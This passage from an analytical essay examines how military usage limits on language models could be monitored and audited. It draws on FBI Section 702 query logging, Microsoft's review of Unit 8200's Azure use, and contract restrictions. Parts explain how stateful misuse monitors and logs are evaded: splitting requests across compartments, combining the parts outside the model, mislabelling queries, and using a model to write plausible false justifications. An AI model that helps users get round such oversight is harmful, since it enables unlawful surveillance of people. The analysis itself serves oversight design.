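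A user may also combine the parts outside any language model. Analyst E could have combined the four files in a spreadsheet, and the record would then contain the files but not show that anyone had combined them. The same gap exists in Maven, where much of the targeting work happens outside the language model. Glukhov and colleagues described the general problem in 2023: the user can keep the plan for combining the parts where no filter can read it.

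Azarafrooz adds that parts often accumulate in ordinary places such as a database entry or a shared folder, usually with no note of which prompt produced them. A summary that a model wrote in March could go into a briefing in June, and by then perhaps nobody would know that a model wrote it. An assessor who started from the briefing would have to find the original conversation by comparing texts, which becomes harder each time somebody edits the document. Linking records properly would help, but only for systems that keep them.

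Compartments are the hardest obstacle because they are designed to stop people from putting the parts together. They may have separate networks, accounts and access lists. A stateful monitor on one network can't compare conversations there with those on another. An assessor cleared for one compartment would see what an analyst there sees, which might be a month of translations and nothing about their purpose.

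Giving the assessor access to every compartment would solve this, but security officers would have good reason to object. The assessor would know more about the programme than almost anyone working on it, and a spy could learn about every compartment by stealing the assessor's combined file. The file could also invade people's privacy. The ethics statement in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions", and one that combined the shipyard requests would hold a second copy of the dossiers on 6,000 Americans.

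Software could link some of the parts without showing anyone their contents. Each network could report only a code computed from each file it handled, and an inspector could use matches between networks to decide where to ask for access. This would work if staff openly passed the same files around, but it would fail as soon as someone retyped a list or changed its format, which people do every day for innocent reasons. An official who already oversees all the compartments could instead join the parts and check the whole against the limits, but that official might well be the one who had authorised the work.

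## What a log would have to contain, and what it would still miss

An assessor who has linked the five shipyard requests still has to ask for the workers' consent forms. The military could save that step by requiring users, when they send a request, to log facts such as whether the workers consented. The table shows what each field of the log would add.

| Field | Deciding fact it bears on | Who has to be honest | What it misses |
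|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output | Content requested | Whoever runs the logging software | Anything people do outside the model |
| Account and role | Purpose, but only weakly | Users, who may share a login | A request that someone types for somebody else |
| Source of the data | Whose data is involved | The office that loaded the file, and its supplier | The nationality of each person in the file |
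| Stated purpose | Purpose | The user | A lie, or a second purpose |
| Legal authority | Legal authority | The official who approved the work | Whether a court would agree |
| Linked task | Scale, and sometimes purpose | Whoever assigns the task numbers | Work under another number or without a model |
| Use of the answer | What is done with the answer | Everyone who handles it later | Uses that nobody reports |

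### One entry, field by field

Suppose a naval base in Virginia uses a model under OpenAI's amended clause, which forbids deliberate tracking of U.S. persons, including with purchased data. On 2 July a user uploads a file of phone movements and types, "List the phones that were at 14 Harbour Street on at least three evenings in June." The model returns 31 phone codes. The address is a hall where foreign sailors drink and an American dockworkers' union meets. The request is permitted if the user is looking for crew members of a foreign freighter who have been watching the base's piers, but forbidden if the user wants to know who goes to the union meetings.

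The prompt and output are consistent with both explanations, and so is the account, which belongs to an analyst in the base's security office. The source field is more useful because it shows that the file came from a data broker and covers phones in the city. The assessor now knows that the clause covers this kind of data and that most of the phones in the file probably belong to Americans, but still doesn't know who owns these 31 phones.

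The analyst enters the purpose as "identify crew of the freighter Aldra who may be observing the piers". An analyst spying on the union could enter the same words, but they include a claim that somebody can check. If port records show that the Aldra spent June in Rotterdam, the analyst lied, though a careful liar would name a ship that was in port. The authority field contains the number of an inquiry that the base's lawyer approved on 30 June for the Aldra's crew only. From this the assessor can see what the analyst was allowed to look for, which may differ from what the analyst wanted.

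The linked requests could show whether the analyst was interested in the crew or the union. On 5 July, under the same inquiry number, the analyst asked which of the 31 phones left with the Aldra when it sailed on 28 June. Nine did. Someone interested in the crew would next ask about those nine, while someone interested in the union would ask about the 22 that stayed. If the next request is "Where do the 22 spend the night?", the assessor has good reason to suspect a breach, although one of the 22 might belong to someone on shore who helped the crew. The last field could remove the remaining doubt by showing either that the office passed nine phone codes to counter-intelligence investigators or that it gave 22 names to the dockworkers' employer.

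An investigator can tell from the entry whether the use was permitted only if the analyst keeps using the model and fills in the log truthfully. If the analyst copied the 31 codes into a spreadsheet, did the rest of the work there and entered "no further action", the log would be the same in both stories. But the analyst who was targeting the union would have signed a false statement, and an investigator who later found the spreadsheet could prove it.

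### How the FBI logs searches for Americans

The FBI already keeps a log much like this for searches, called *queries*, of Section 702 data, which includes Americans' messages to foreign targets. FBI staff may search the data for a particular American's name, phone number or email address. A query may contain only an email address, which isn't enough to tell whether the query is lawful.

*A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes the legal test for a query. The person making the query must be looking for foreign intelligence and must have specific facts that make the query reasonably likely to find some. The query must also be narrow enough not to bring up other material unnecessarily. An agent who searches for an Ohio engineer's email address because a foreign spy keeps writing to it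 could meet the test, but a colleague who searches for the same address to find out whether the engineer has anything to hide would fail it.

From about 2016, lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division, who review the FBI's queries, found a growing number that broke the rules. Agents could run thousands of names at once, so one bad decision could produce thousands of violations. One agent's batch covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2018 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the FBI's procedures, as agents were applying them, violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches. The court also objected that the FBI, unlike the other three agencies with access to the data, did not make staff write down why they were searching for an American.

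In 2019 the FBI began asking agents for a reason but let them pick one from a menu. In 2021 the court doubted that picking from a menu amounted to stating facts, and that autumn the FBI made agents write the reason in their own words. It had also changed its software that summer to leave Section 702 data out of searches unless the user chose to include it, and had started requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. From March 2022 agents needed approval from senior officials to search for politicians or journalists. A 2024 law required a lawyer or supervisor to approve every search about a U.S. person beforehand, except in emergencies, and required the Justice Department to audit each one within 180 days.

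The number of queries about U.S. persons fell steeply, and so did the share of reviewed queries that failed the legal test.

| Year to November | FBI queries about U.S. persons | Reviewed queries that failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 | 9.4% |
| 2022 | 119,383 | 3.1% |
| 2023 | 57,094 | No figure |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Under 1% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | No figure |

The percentages cover slightly different periods from the counts, and the last percentage is for the year starting in April 2024. One large hacking investigation inflated the count for 2021. The count for 2025 comes from an FBI letter described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

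In the year from April 2024, the lawyers reviewed 9,089 queries that agents had labelled as being about U.S. persons and found that 127 broke the rules. Of these, 68 failed the legal test itself. Typing errors accounted for 37 of the 68. In another 13, the agent searched too broadly, usually because they left out a filter that a lawyer had approved. Only 18 lacked sufficient facts. Most of the other violations were queries that no lawyer had approved in advance.

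This is a large improvement, but the written reasons don't explain all of it. Many of the earlier violations came from agents who didn't realise they were searching Section 702 data, and the software change stopped most of those. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thought the written reasons had probably helped, but did not try to measure the effect of each reform.

The audits also depend on agents labelling their queries correctly. When the lawyers checked 10,667 queries labelled as being about foreigners, they found 64 about U.S. persons. In a separate case, an employee deliberately used the wrong label to see the results without writing a reason, although the query would have passed the legal test.

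### What the auditors had

The lawyers, who work outside the FBI, get its log of queries every week. They can ask an agent for more information, and they interview agents and their supervisors during some reviews. They cannot open the search system themselves, so they have to trust that the log is complete.

The log was incomplete. The system had a filter that let users pick one person from a list of people in contact with a target and see only that person's messages. Each use amounted to a new query, but the software did not log it or ask for a reason. The lawyers, who sometimes watch agents use the system, learned of the filter in August 2024 and had no way to check its past uses. They judged that most of those uses had probably met the legal test if the original query had, because the filter only narrowed that query's results. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 and restored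 it later that year with logging.

The Brennan Center for Justice's *FISA Section 702* (2026) argues that the true number of queries in 2024 is "unknown and likely unknowable", and that nobody should take the reported compliance at face value. It cites press reports that a classified court opinion from March 2026 found that the FBI was using another such filter and that the NSA and CIA had similar tools. The American Prospect (2026) reported in May that the Senate intelligence committee had asked the government to release the opinion within 15 days. The government had still not published the court's March order by early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*.

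The government's defenders have evidence too. The federal privacy board found that queries about U.S. persons had helped to stop several threats to life and infrastructure, according to the Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a fact sheet from the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, puts compliance at 98.9%. That figure covers only queries that the FBI identified and the lawyers reviewed, so it leaves out any that the software failed to log.

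Auditors also need a reason for each search, written at the time. Months later, agents may not remember why they searched for someone, and a reason written before the search can't be adjusted to fit the results. In 2023, the FBI began requiring the reason before the search, after some users found ways to read the results without giving one.

Language models could make these statements less useful. The FBI's audit office is developing a tool to help agents check queries, and its developers are considering using machine learning to help agents write acceptable reasons. This could improve the wording, but an auditor treats the reason as evidence of what the agent knew, and a language model can write a convincing reason for an agent who knew nothing. Anyone on a military network with a chatbot can already use it to write reasons this way.

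The auditors' findings mattered because they went to a court. The Justice Department must tell the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court about every violation it discovers. When the department reported that in three months the FBI had not made a single query about a U.S. person solely to find evidence of a crime, the court wrote that this "strains credulity". No court routinely receives reports on whether the Pentagon is keeping to a usage limit in a contract. A developer could sue or end the contract, but only if it found out about the breach.

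Even a complete log would not settle what the law requires. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* describes a ruling by a federal court in New York that the government needs a warrant to search Section 702 data for a U.S. person. Under that ruling, a query with a truthful reason and a lawyer's approval could still be unconstitutional.

The arrangement may not last either. Congress had scheduled the requirement to audit every query about a U.S. person to end by 20 April 2026, and Section 702 itself lapsed in June. However, the court still oversees the surveillance it has already approved, according to the Congressional Research Service.

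### What it would cost to copy the FBI

The FBI's lawyers had about 25 queries a day to review. A military network with a million messages a month would produce about 1,300 times as many, and nobody could write or review a justification for each. The FBI avoided a similar problem by requiring a written justification when agents look for an American in Section 702 data, but not when they search other files. A military network could do the same for purchased location data, so the analyst in Virginia would have to give a reason while a colleague summarising a maintenance manual would not.

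The paperwork may also discourage legitimate work. FBI staff told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that colleagues were afraid of "FISA jail", their name for the penalties for a bad query, though none of the staff who said this admitted to being reluctant to search themselves. Several officials worried that agents were missing threats. The fear of penalties seems exaggerated, since the FBI found negligence in only six of the more than 800 cases it examined. At one field office that requires a written reason for every query, including those about foreigners, agents said they liked the protection this gave them. But The Record reported that only 28% of queries in 2025 returned any Section 702 information, which makes the form harder to justify to a busy agent.

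### Microsoft and Unit 8200

A company that can't read its customer's log may still find evidence in its own accounts. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud service to store phone calls from mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit's unofficial mantra was "a million calls an hour", according to CTech. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

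*Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), a message to staff from the company's president, explained that Microsoft had not opened the customer's files because it had promised its customers privacy. It examined its own financial statements, internal documents and staff messages, which contained evidence about how much Azure storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and about its use of AI services. Smith wrote that the evidence supported "elements" of the Guardian's report. On 25 September, seven weeks after the article, he announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's storage and AI services.

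Storage records are useful in a case like this because recorded calls take up a lot of space. If each call took one megabyte, a million calls an hour would fill 24 terabytes a day. But the records can't show whose voices are on the recordings or whether the callers were legitimate targets. Microsoft had to learn from the press what the storage was for, and Smith acknowledged that the reporters' sources had information the company could not access. The partial evidence was enough because Microsoft was deciding what to sell and to whom, and that decision requires much less proof than a court does.

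Billing records would be a poorer guide to how a customer uses a language model. The 31 phone codes from Harbour Street fit in a kilobyte, so the request would cost almost nothing. Profiling millions of people would produce a noticeable bill, but translating a foreign army's radio traffic might cost a similar amount.

Relying on journalists also means acting late. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and intelligence sources said it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud, according to Guardian reporting relayed by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Lawfare reported that Israeli military officials told local media the unit had expected to lose access and had backed up its data. Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but probably did not stop it. The Pentagon could also move work to another supplier.

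### Making forbidden use look different

A developer and its customer could instead restrict what the model is connected to, so that a breach would require something permitted work never involves. If they banned purchased location data from the system in Virginia, the Harbour Street request would be suspicious in itself, because it would need the banned data.

The FBI's experience with batches of queries suggests that restrictions can work. Agents ran 51 batches in the spring of 2022. In September 2023, the FBI began requiring a lawyer's approval for every batch, and agents then ran no more than ten in any quarter up to the spring of 2025. The lawyers found two queries in those batches that failed the legal test, compared with tens of thousands in the batches from 2019 to 2021.

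OpenAI already excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies and keeps its models off devices such as drones. Here are four restrictions a contract could contain and the permitted work each would affect.

| Restriction | What a breach would then involve | Permitted work that would suffer |
|---|---|---|
| No accounts for intelligence agencies | Another office sending an agency's requests | Urgent analysis by the people best trained for it |
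| Approved data sources only | A file that is not on the list | Work on new material, such as documents that troops captured that morning |
| A lawyer's approval for any list of more than 100 people | A long list without an approval number, or many lists of 99 | Vetting recruits or planning an evacuation |
| No link to weapons software | A new connection, or a person copying the output across | Missile defence, where seconds matter |

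A ban on purchased location data would stop both the analyst targeting the union and the one looking for the Aldra's crew. The Pentagon could reasonably object to losing the second search to prevent the first. An approval procedure is less drastic but can be slow. Some FBI requests to search for politicians, journalists and other sensitive subjects went unanswered for weeks or months.

Cutting the link to weapons could introduce errors if a person must then copy coordinates from one screen to another. Typing errors caused more than half of the FBI queries that failed the legal test in the year from April 2024, and a wrong digit in a set of coordinates could kill people.

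Requiring approval for long lists probably has the best balance of benefit and burden of the four. Offices usually plan a large vetting exercise or evacuation drill in advance, so a lawyer has time to review it, and the rule directly addresses the scale that makes surveillance "mass". It would not protect the union members in Virginia, because there were only 31 phones.

### Who would read the log

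The Pentagon does not want its suppliers to oversee it. According to Axios, it argued that Anthropic was getting inappropriately involved in how the military could use the company's technology in sensitive operations. A supplier that read a full log would be much more involved than one that asked about a single raid.

A more detailed log would also do more harm if it were stolen. The Harbour Street prompt reveals little to an outsider, but the purpose field identifies the ship under suspicion, and the last field shows which investigators are on the case. A foreign intelligence service that stole a month of such entries would learn what the base knew and what it had missed. The Pentagon therefore has a strong case for not letting a software company hold the log.

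OpenAI's Principles for National Security Partnerships state that OpenAI "is not the right institution to oversee government use of AI" and that in very sensitive settings its own visibility "may appropriately be limited". They assign that oversight to government officials who have the necessary authority, expertise and access, supported by audit logs where the risk warrants them. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with the February announcement, in which OpenAI promised to verify independently that nobody had crossed its red lines.

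Government auditors could read the full log and give the developer only their conclusions, much as the Justice Department's lawyers read the FBI's log and report to a court. But those lawyers check whether the FBI has obeyed the law, while a usage limit may forbid things that the government considers lawful, such as tracking an American through purchased data. The Pentagon would have to agree to have its auditors look for breaches of its promise to the developer as well as breaches of the law.

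Zero data retention makes it even harder for the developer to investigate. If a newspaper reported in December that the base had been tracking union members, the developer could not open the request from 2 July or run a better classifier over July's traffic. It could connect the July requests only if a monitor had linked them at the time. Much like Microsoft's staff, the developer's staff would have bills, and probably account names and times, but no content.

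An agreement that the developer will keep nothing restricts only the developer, so the military could still keep its own copy of the prompts and outputs. The Justice Department had up to 180 days to audit an FBI query, and a comparable audit of a model's use would need those records to last at least that long. The same contract could require the military to keep the full log for a year, on a system where users can add entries but cannot change or delete them.
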